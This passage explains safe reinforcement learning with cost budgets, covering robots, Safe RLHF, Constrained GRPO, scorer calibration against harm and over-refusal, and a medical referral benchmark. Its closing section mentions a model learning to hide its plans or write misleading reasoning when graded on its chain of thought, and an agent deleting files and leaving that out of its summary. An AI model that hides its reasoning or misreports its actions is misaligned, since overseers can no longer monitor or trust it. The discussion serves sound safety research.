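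Vignola and colleagues then used five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process to train a real remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres. The guarantee doesn't apply to this version. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed minor contacts. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy, then trained for 75 episodes with each of three seeds. SBSRL improved on the initial policy and stayed within budget, while a version that used the average cost prediction incurred higher costs during training.

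SBSRL also stayed within budget throughout online training in five simulated tasks, over 25 runs per task. But those runs began with data from a policy that may have been unsafe, and this result doesn't count any violations in that data.

### Shortening rollouts when models disagree

In an earlier approach, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, trained CPO largely on predicted rollouts. They derived a bound on a new policy's true cost, which adds this allowance for error to the model's prediction:

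$$\frac{4\delta_C}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2 + 2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities, $\epsilon_m$ is the largest difference between the model's transition probabilities and the real ones, and $\delta_C$ is the largest one-step error in the predicted future cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both differences at 0.01, the allowance is about $12\delta_C$, compared with $4\delta_C$ for a perfect model. If the policy doesn't change, the allowance is zero no matter how inaccurate the model is, because the bound starts from the old policy's true cost.

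The largest differences are impractical to calculate, so the CMBPO algorithm uses the average disagreement among several networks as a substitute for model error. It starts predicted rollouts from recorded states and stops each one when its accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. For example, if the limit is 1, a rollout lasts about 50 steps on an empty pavement with disagreement of 0.02 per step, and about 5 steps in a crowd with disagreement of 0.2 per step. When average disagreement rises, CMBPO also mixes in more real data.

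Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on three simulated running tasks and report that it matched the performance of model-free methods while using 10 to 20 times fewer real samples. The table gives the total cost, in thousands, that each method accumulated before it found a policy that met the constraint and earned a set reward. TRPO-Lagrangian combines a trust region with an adjustable multiplier.

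| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot avoiding walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Half-cheetah behind a moving obstacle | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Four-legged robot running in a circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

CMBPO kept to its cost limit slightly less consistently during training than the other constrained methods, but its total cost was lower because it needed far fewer steps. The reduction compared with the best alternative ranged from less than twofold for the half-cheetah to about 21-fold for the robot avoiding walls. The comparison used only four seeds for CMBPO and two for each alternative. CMBPO also did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, where the robot can't observe the full state.

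### Predicting collisions from video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its world model, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, predicts eight future frames from each group of eight proposed actions.

A much smaller network estimates the cost. It takes the world model's internal representation of the current scene and the proposed actions, and outputs the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so a few dangerous steps can raise it noticeably even in a long rollout. For example, if a 240-step rollout has four steps with a contact probability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.02, its cost is 0.24, whereas the average over all steps would be 0.03.

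An adjustable multiplier keeps the average cost of each group of 16 predicted rollouts near or below a budget of 0.2. The policy update, GRPO, compares the rollouts within each group. For each set of four tasks, the researchers trained the world model and cost network on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. For a real robot arm, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all the collision data came from simulation.

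The table compares SafeDojo with its starting policy and two other methods. SafeVLA has a safety constraint but no world model, and WMPO has a world model but no safety constraint. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that completed the task, followed by the percentage that did so without touching an obstacle.

| Method | Simulation, obstacle near the target | Simulation, obstacle along the path | Real robot arm |
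|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1 / 39.0 | 52.1 / 43.4 | 20 / 10 |
| SafeVLA | 54.3 / 45.0 | 56.5 / 49.5 | 40 / 36 |
| WMPO | 60.6 / 44.9 | 55.8 / 46.1 | 52 / 18 |
| SafeDojo | 64.5 / 53.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 | 76 / 70 |

Training used only the first obstacle arrangement. With the second, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were about equally safe. The gap on the real arm is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance, although it comes from only ten attempts at each of five tasks. WMPO's many collisions there suggest that the world model alone doesn't make a policy safe.

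A policy could meet the budget on predicted cost and still touch obstacles often. In one simulated task, the selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but touched an obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The budget permits some collisions because if three of 16 rollouts had the maximum cost of 1 and the rest had zero cost, the average would be 0.19, which is within the budget. The researchers also warn that the world model's errors can accumulate over long rollouts, making its cost estimates less reliable. The cost network distinguished contact from safe steps least accurately in the longest tasks.

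## Sampled responses and safety budgets in language-model training

A language model writes its response one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the prompt is the start state, each token is an action, and the finished response is a rollout. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the trainer knows the transition probabilities exactly. The trainer still has to sample, because there are too many possible responses to score them all. If the model works as an agent that uses tools or talks to people, the rollout is the whole run, and people's reactions are as hard to predict as a pedestrian's.

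A trainer can generate as many responses as needed from exactly the same prompt, whereas a robot on a street can rarely be restarted from exactly the same situation. Measuring the cost is harder than with a robot, because a distance sensor can't detect a harmful response. The cost comes instead from a *scorer*, usually another neural network that takes the response as input and outputs a number.

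### Safe RLHF

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A single preference has to cover both helpfulness and safety. If somebody asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so annotators have to decide which matters more.

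Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank the two qualities separately. The annotators also labelled each response, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the harmlessness data trained a cost model. If $C(y)$ is the cost of response $y$, the model's probability that people find $y$ more harmful than $y'$ is

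$$\sigma\big(C(y)-C(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Comparisons alone can't support a budget, because adding 5 to every cost would leave them unchanged but could put the average over its limit. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels, with $\sigma(C(y))$ as the probability that response $y$ is harmful. A cost of 0 then means a 50% probability of harm, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

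The original aim was a cost of at most 0 for every possible response. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, Safe RLHF limits the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a setting that makes the limit stricter. Unlike the robot's close steps, these costs can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −2.6. The policy passes with $d = 2$ even though one response in ten is almost certainly harmful.

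Safe RLHF uses a multiplier that adapts to measured cost. The researchers applied the method to a model with 7 billion parameters in three rounds, collecting new comparisons and retraining both scorers each time. Most of the safety-related prompts soon stopped producing harmful responses, so from the second round the researchers attacked the model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Like FDPI's second policy, these attacks were meant to supply violations that the improving policy no longer produced. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

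Later work extends or simplifies this design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies it to models that also read images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its response. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models to train from three to two. They use the fact that, for a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

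$$C(y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta\log Z\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it, and $Z$ depends only on the prompt. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels $Z$, so harmfulness comparisons can train the policy without a cost model. The reward difference comes from another language model trained on helpfulness comparisons.

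Recorded comparisons help only with the kinds of responses they cover. Because their guarantees depend on this coverage, Du and colleagues also describe a version that collects new comparisons and gives the policy a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

To calculate a response's advantage, the trainer needs the policy's average reward for that prompt. PPO usually estimates this average with a critic, which for a language model is typically a second network of about the same size. *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it, the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and calculates

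$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. The rest of the update resembles PPO's, with clipped probability ratios and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Because the advantage depends entirely on the other responses in the group, trainers often use far more samples per prompt than with PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

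Suppose one of eight responses is harmful and the trainer standardizes the costs in the same way. The average cost is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the harmful response gets a standardized cost of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four of the eight were harmful, each harmful response would get 1 and each of the others −1, so a harmful response has more influence when it is the only one than when it is one of several.

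### Groups without a cost signal

If no response in the group is harmful, all the costs are equal and there is nothing to compare. Such a group is *silent* about cost, although its rewards may still differ. With a violation rate of 5% and eight responses, the chance of this is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66.$$

About two-thirds of the groups therefore contribute nothing to the part of the update that reduces cost. The table assumes the same violation rate for every prompt.

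| Violation rate | Silent groups, 8 responses each | Silent groups, 64 responses each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | Almost none |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one violation, but they don't produce more violations for the same amount of computation. If 5% of responses violate the constraint, 512 responses contain about 26 violations whether the trainer divides them into 8 groups or 64.

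The share can be much higher if violations are concentrated on a few prompts. Suppose one prompt in 20 always leads to a harmful response and the others never do. The violation rate is still 5%, but every group is silent because its responses are either all harmful or all harmless. With a budget of 2%, the multiplier would keep rising because the average cost includes silent groups, but every cost advantage it multiplies would be zero.

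Graded scores avoid exact ties but can create a false signal. If half the responses score 0.01 for harm and the other half score 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation gives them the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. The update could then reflect noise in the scorer.

### Why the order of normalization matters

A constrained version of GRPO has to combine reward with cost, and the obvious way is to subtract the weighted cost from the weighted reward and then standardize the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that this distorts the multipliers. The combined score is

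$$S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \lambda_C C_i,$$

where the two weights add up to 1 in their method. Suppose all eight responses earn the same reward and one violates the constraint. The scores then differ only through $\lambda_C C_i$, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\lambda_C$. The violating response gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.01 or 0.9.

When the rewards also differ, the effective weight on cost is

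$$\lambda_C\,\frac{\text{std}(C)}{\text{std}(S)},$$

and similarly for reward. Suppose both multipliers are 0.5, reward and cost are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5. The effective weights are then 0.20 for reward and 0.98 for cost. In a group with the two standard deviations swapped, the weights are reversed, although the multipliers haven't changed.

Girgis and colleagues attribute the imbalance between reward and cost to the shared denominator, $\text{std}(S)$. Within one group, however, the denominator divides both by the same amount, so it can't change their balance. The imbalance there comes from their different spreads. The denominator does change how much each group counts in the whole batch, which can alter the direction of the update.

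Their solution, Constrained GRPO, standardizes reward and cost separately before combining them:

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \lambda_C Z_{C,i}.$$

In the first example, the violating response now gets an advantage of −0.03 with a multiplier of 0.01 and −2.4 with a multiplier of 0.9. Groups that gave no signal before still give none. Girgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the method no longer exactly matches the original constrained problem. Standardizing multiplies yes-or-no costs by about 3 in a group with one violation in eight, but only by 2 in a group with four in eight.

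### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders of normalization on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each kind of violation had a limit of 1%. When reward and cost were combined before normalization, both violation rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalization, the rates rose towards the limit and the results were more consistent over five random seeds. The near-zero rates came from an accident of scaling that could equally make a constraint too weak, so they are not an advantage of combining first.

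This happened in the driving experiments, which used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of cases. With the combined score, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum, but the policy kept missing the target. The overall score in the table is zero for any scene in which the car breaks one of these rules or runs a red light, and otherwise depends on progress and comfort.

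| Method | No at-fault collision, real scenes | On drivable area, real scenes | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained, normalized first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
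| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalizing first gave better results than combining first on every measure in the table, though neither version reached 99% on collisions or the drivable area. PPO-Lagrangian, which needs a critic, caused fewer collisions and did better on the unfamiliar synthetic scenes. Training directly on the overall score made the model worse than before. When every attempt in a group breaks a rule, all the scores are zero, so the group gives the model nothing to learn from.

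The mathematics experiments rewarded short solutions to grade-school problems and treated correctness as one of the constraints. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 73.1% of the problems with the combined score and 88.7% with separate normalization. Its solutions averaged 120 and 257 tokens respectively, so the combined score had let the model shorten its solutions by sacrificing correctness. PPO-Lagrangian did about as well at this size, with 89.1%, but far worse than Constrained GRPO on the two smaller models. These results support normalizing the reward and constraints separately before combining them, although wrong answers are a poor proxy for harmful behaviour.

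### A scorer's two uses

In the preprint *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to a safety problem and finds a second fault, this one in the scorer. Han trains a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, including some hidden in images. The training sets two budgets of 10%, one for helping with harmful requests and one for refusing harmless ones (*over-refusal*).

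The scorer is a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model that answers set questions about each response. For a harmful prompt, it gives the probability $p_h$ that the response provides real help. For a benign prompt, it gives the probability $p_r$ that the response is a refusal and the probability $p_f$ that it is useful. The reward before any penalty is

$$r_0 = \begin{cases} 1-p_h & \text{for a harmful prompt},\\ 0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1-p_r) & \text{for a benign prompt}.\end{cases}$$

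Each multiplier penalizes the corresponding violation.

The policy update compares these probabilities across responses to the same prompt, so the scorer must rank those responses correctly. The multiplier update compares the average probability with the budget, so that average must match the true violation rate. A scorer can rank responses correctly and still get the average wrong. If it doubled every probability below one half, the ranking of those responses would stay the same, but a true rate of 6% would appear as 12% and exceed the budget.

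Let $h$ be the true violation rate, $\varepsilon$ the budget, and $b$ the scorer's average minus $h$. If we ignore noise, the multiplier can settle in three ways.

| Final multiplier | True violation rate | Example with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|
| Between zero and its cap | $h = \varepsilon - b$ | The scorer reads 4 points too high, so the rate settles at 6% |
| Zero | $h \le \varepsilon - b$ | The scorer reads 5 points too low, so a rate of 12% passes |
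| At its cap | $h \ge \varepsilon - b$ | The scorer reads 16 points too high, so the rate would have to be −6% |

The last example is close to what happened in the experiments. On benign training prompts, the scorer's average refusal probability was 18%, while a separate judge model labelled only 2% of the responses as refusals. As with a checker that wrongly flags safe rollouts, the refusal budget was impossible to meet. Each training step raised the multiplier by half the measured excess, or about 0.04. This would add up to 3.2 over the 80 steps, and the actual value reached 2.8. The model was therefore under growing pressure not to refuse, although it hardly ever refused a benign request, and this pressure made the harm budget much less effective.

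Han confirmed the three outcomes with another scorer, Jev, by changing its probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power of 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, drove both multipliers to their cap of 10. Cubing each probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, reduced both multipliers to zero and left harm on new prompts at 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified scorer. The outcomes were the same for all three random seeds.

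### Choosing prompts and calibrating the scorer

To reduce silent groups, Han selected the harmful prompts in advance. The untrained model answered each of 598 candidates four times, and a judge model labelled the answers. Han kept the 130 prompts that produced at least one harmful and one harmless answer, and trained on 120 of them. The benign prompts were 200 harmless requests that look risky.

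A *calibration map* corrects the scorer's bias by converting its probabilities into ones that match observed rates. For example, if responses score around 0.18 and the judge labels 2% of them as refusals, the map turns 0.18 into 0.02. Han fitted the maps to about 200 of the judge's labels per question, which reduced the bias to about one percentage point.

The labelled responses came from all stages of a training run without budgets, because the scorer's bias can change as the policy changes. The bias on refusals stayed between 14 and 18 points. The scorer underestimated harm by 24 points early on, but that error later shrank, so a map fitted only to the first responses would have been wrong by the end.

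Only the penalties and multiplier updates use the mapped probabilities. The reward $r_0$ uses the raw probabilities. The map is a step function that gives many different responses the same value, so using it in the reward would create new silent groups. When Han also used the map in the reward, harm rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in a test with Jev.

The multiplier also has to affect the policy. Without a map, the reward minus the penalty on a harmful prompt is $1-(1+\lambda)p_h$, so the factor $1+\lambda$ cancels when standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In runs with this fault and calibrated scores, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harm was no lower than without a budget. Han tested two remedies, normalizing separately as in Constrained GRPO and omitting the division.

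### Harm and over-refusal on new prompts

The main test used 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not in the training data. A judge model labelled the responses, and the table gives the percentage that were harmful, averaged over three seeds. Without a budget, separate normalization is the same as standard GRPO.

| Method | No budget | Uncalibrated budgets | Calibrated budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate normalization | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
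| No division by the standard deviation | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

With either remedy, calibration reduced harm more than adding the budgets did. The result of 4.8% was lower than standard GRPO's in every seed. On a separate set of attacks hidden in optimized images, harm fell from 28.9% with standard GRPO to 23.6% with uncalibrated budgets and 12.8% with calibrated ones. When the model answered each adversarial prompt three times, as it might if a user repeated the request, calibration cut the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer from 19.2% to 10.3%.

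Over-refusal depends on which benign requests the test contains. On 100 held-out requests that look risky, the rate was 1.3% for standard GRPO, 2.7% with uncalibrated budgets and 4.0% with calibrated ones. On a set of 400 benign queries, it was at most 2% after calibration. Calibration may slightly increase over-refusal, though each percentage point in the first test is only one request.

Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, almost the same level as calibrated training achieved. But the instructed model refused 25% of the 100 risky-looking requests and 7.3% of the 400 queries. The main benefit of training over a written instruction was therefore fewer unnecessary refusals.

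The 4.8% figure from the test prompts doesn't show that training met its 10% harm budget with room to spare, because the budget applies to the harmful training prompts. Han chose those for their mixed results. The test prompts were not chosen that way, and most came from other benchmarks. The multipliers also may not have settled after 80 steps. Near the end of one calibrated run, the judge labelled 3.2% of the training responses as harmful. If the multiplier had settled above zero, that rate should have been close to 10%, so the multiplier was probably still falling.

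The measured rate of harm also depends on the judge. For one calibrated model, the main judge labelled 7.1% of responses harmful, a judge that could see the images labelled 12.6% harmful, and an estimate based on a person's labels for 200 responses was 8.2%. By all three measures, the calibrated model's rate was well below the uncalibrated model's. The maps were fitted to the main judge's labels, which could have favoured the method when the same judge evaluated it, but maps fitted to another model's labels worked nearly as well (6.6% compared with 6.1%).

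It is unclear how much a larger model would benefit. In a test of an 8-billion-parameter model, the policy already met its budgets and the calibrated multipliers stayed inactive. Uncalibrated budgets raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%, so a biased scorer can increase harm even when the policy needs no correction.

### When the rollout is a medical consultation

In the experiments so far, the scorer judged single responses or plans. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as general practitioners on 2,428 cases based on real visits. In each rollout, the model has up to ten turns to question and examine a simulated patient and order tests. It then either diagnoses and treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The safety costs cover treating a patient who needed a referral and referring one who didn't.

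The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and with Constrained GRPO. The test contained 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 who didn't.

| Method | Correct diagnoses | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The model trained with constraints still missed 82.1% of the required referrals. Its advantage over GRPO was 1.5 percentage points, or three patients, which could easily be chance. It referred 18% of the patients who needed referral and 26% of those who didn't, so it hadn't learned to distinguish the two groups. It chose correctly between treatment and referral in 51.0% of cases, while treating everyone would have been correct in 58.6%.

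Silent groups may be part of the reason. If the model misses 89.6% of referrals and is equally likely to miss one for every patient, 42% of groups of eight consultations contain no correct referral. The share would be higher if some patients' symptoms never prompted one. The researchers also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. If the multiplier reached 6, the cap rather than the budget would have set the strength of the penalty.

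Larger models without this training did better, though still not well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of correct diagnoses, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the referrals. A medical model with 72 billion parameters missed the fewest referrals, 39.3%, and mishandled 60.2% of the patients it should have treated itself. Chen and colleagues warn that the results depend on a simulated patient and on one institution's referral practices.

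### Prompts that selection leaves out

Choosing prompts with mixed results makes training more efficient, but it removes two kinds of prompt that matter for safety. A prompt that always leads to a harmful response is left out because there is no better response for GRPO to reinforce. A prompt that rarely does so usually looks safe in a small sample. If a prompt has a harm rate of $p$, the chance that four samples disagree is

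$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

This is 88% for a harm rate of 50%, 19% for a rate of 5% and 4% for a rate of 1%.

Suppose that, of 100 prompts, 75 never lead to harm, 20 lead to harm half the time and five always do. The overall harm rate is 15%. Selection keeps about 17 or 18 of the mixed prompts and none of the five worst. If training reduces harm on all the mixed prompts to 10% and changes nothing else, the trainer will measure a rate of 10% on the selected prompts. The overall rate will be 7%, and most of the remaining harm will come from the five worst prompts, which were never in the training data.

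Han's results on unseen attacks suggest that some of the improvement carries over to other prompts. It may not reach the worst ones, though, so a trainer has to test them separately. More sampling won't help with a prompt that never gets a safe response. The model first needs an example of one, perhaps from supervised training.

The selection also goes out of date. Han chose the prompts using the untrained model, so many of them probably stopped giving mixed results as the policy improved, while other prompts that had looked safe may have started giving them. Repeating the selection during training would help. Safe RLHF did something similar by adding successful attacks before each new round.

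### Which parts of a run the scorer should read

A recorded run can contain the request, the model's reasoning, its actions and its final answer, and the trainer has to decide which of these to give the scorer. Han's scorer receives the text of the request and the response, but not the images. It never judges whether the request is harmful, because a reward based on that could teach the model to refuse everything. Leaving out the images worked surprisingly well, since a response that helps with a request hidden in an image usually describes what was written there. In the human audit, the text-only judge agreed with the annotator more often than the judge that was also given the images.

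Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, train on the final answer alone, which leaves the model free to reach it by any line of reasoning. They also propose a version with safety constraints, but their experiments cover only consistency on mathematics and trivia questions. Measuring an agent's safety requires scoring its actions as well as its final answer, because it could delete somebody's files and leave that out of an otherwise accurate summary.

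Reading a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT), may add further safety because the model may write down a plan before carrying it out, but penalizing that reasoning could teach it to hide the plan. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* warns that models may learn to produce misleading reasoning if the reward depends on it. OpenAI therefore aims to keep the reasoning out of the reward, but found that the reward had accidentally depended on it in some of its training. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects.

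A trainer can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning and count violations, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. If the monitor finds many more violations than the scorer, the measured cost is too low and the scorer needs correcting before the multiplier can enforce the budget.
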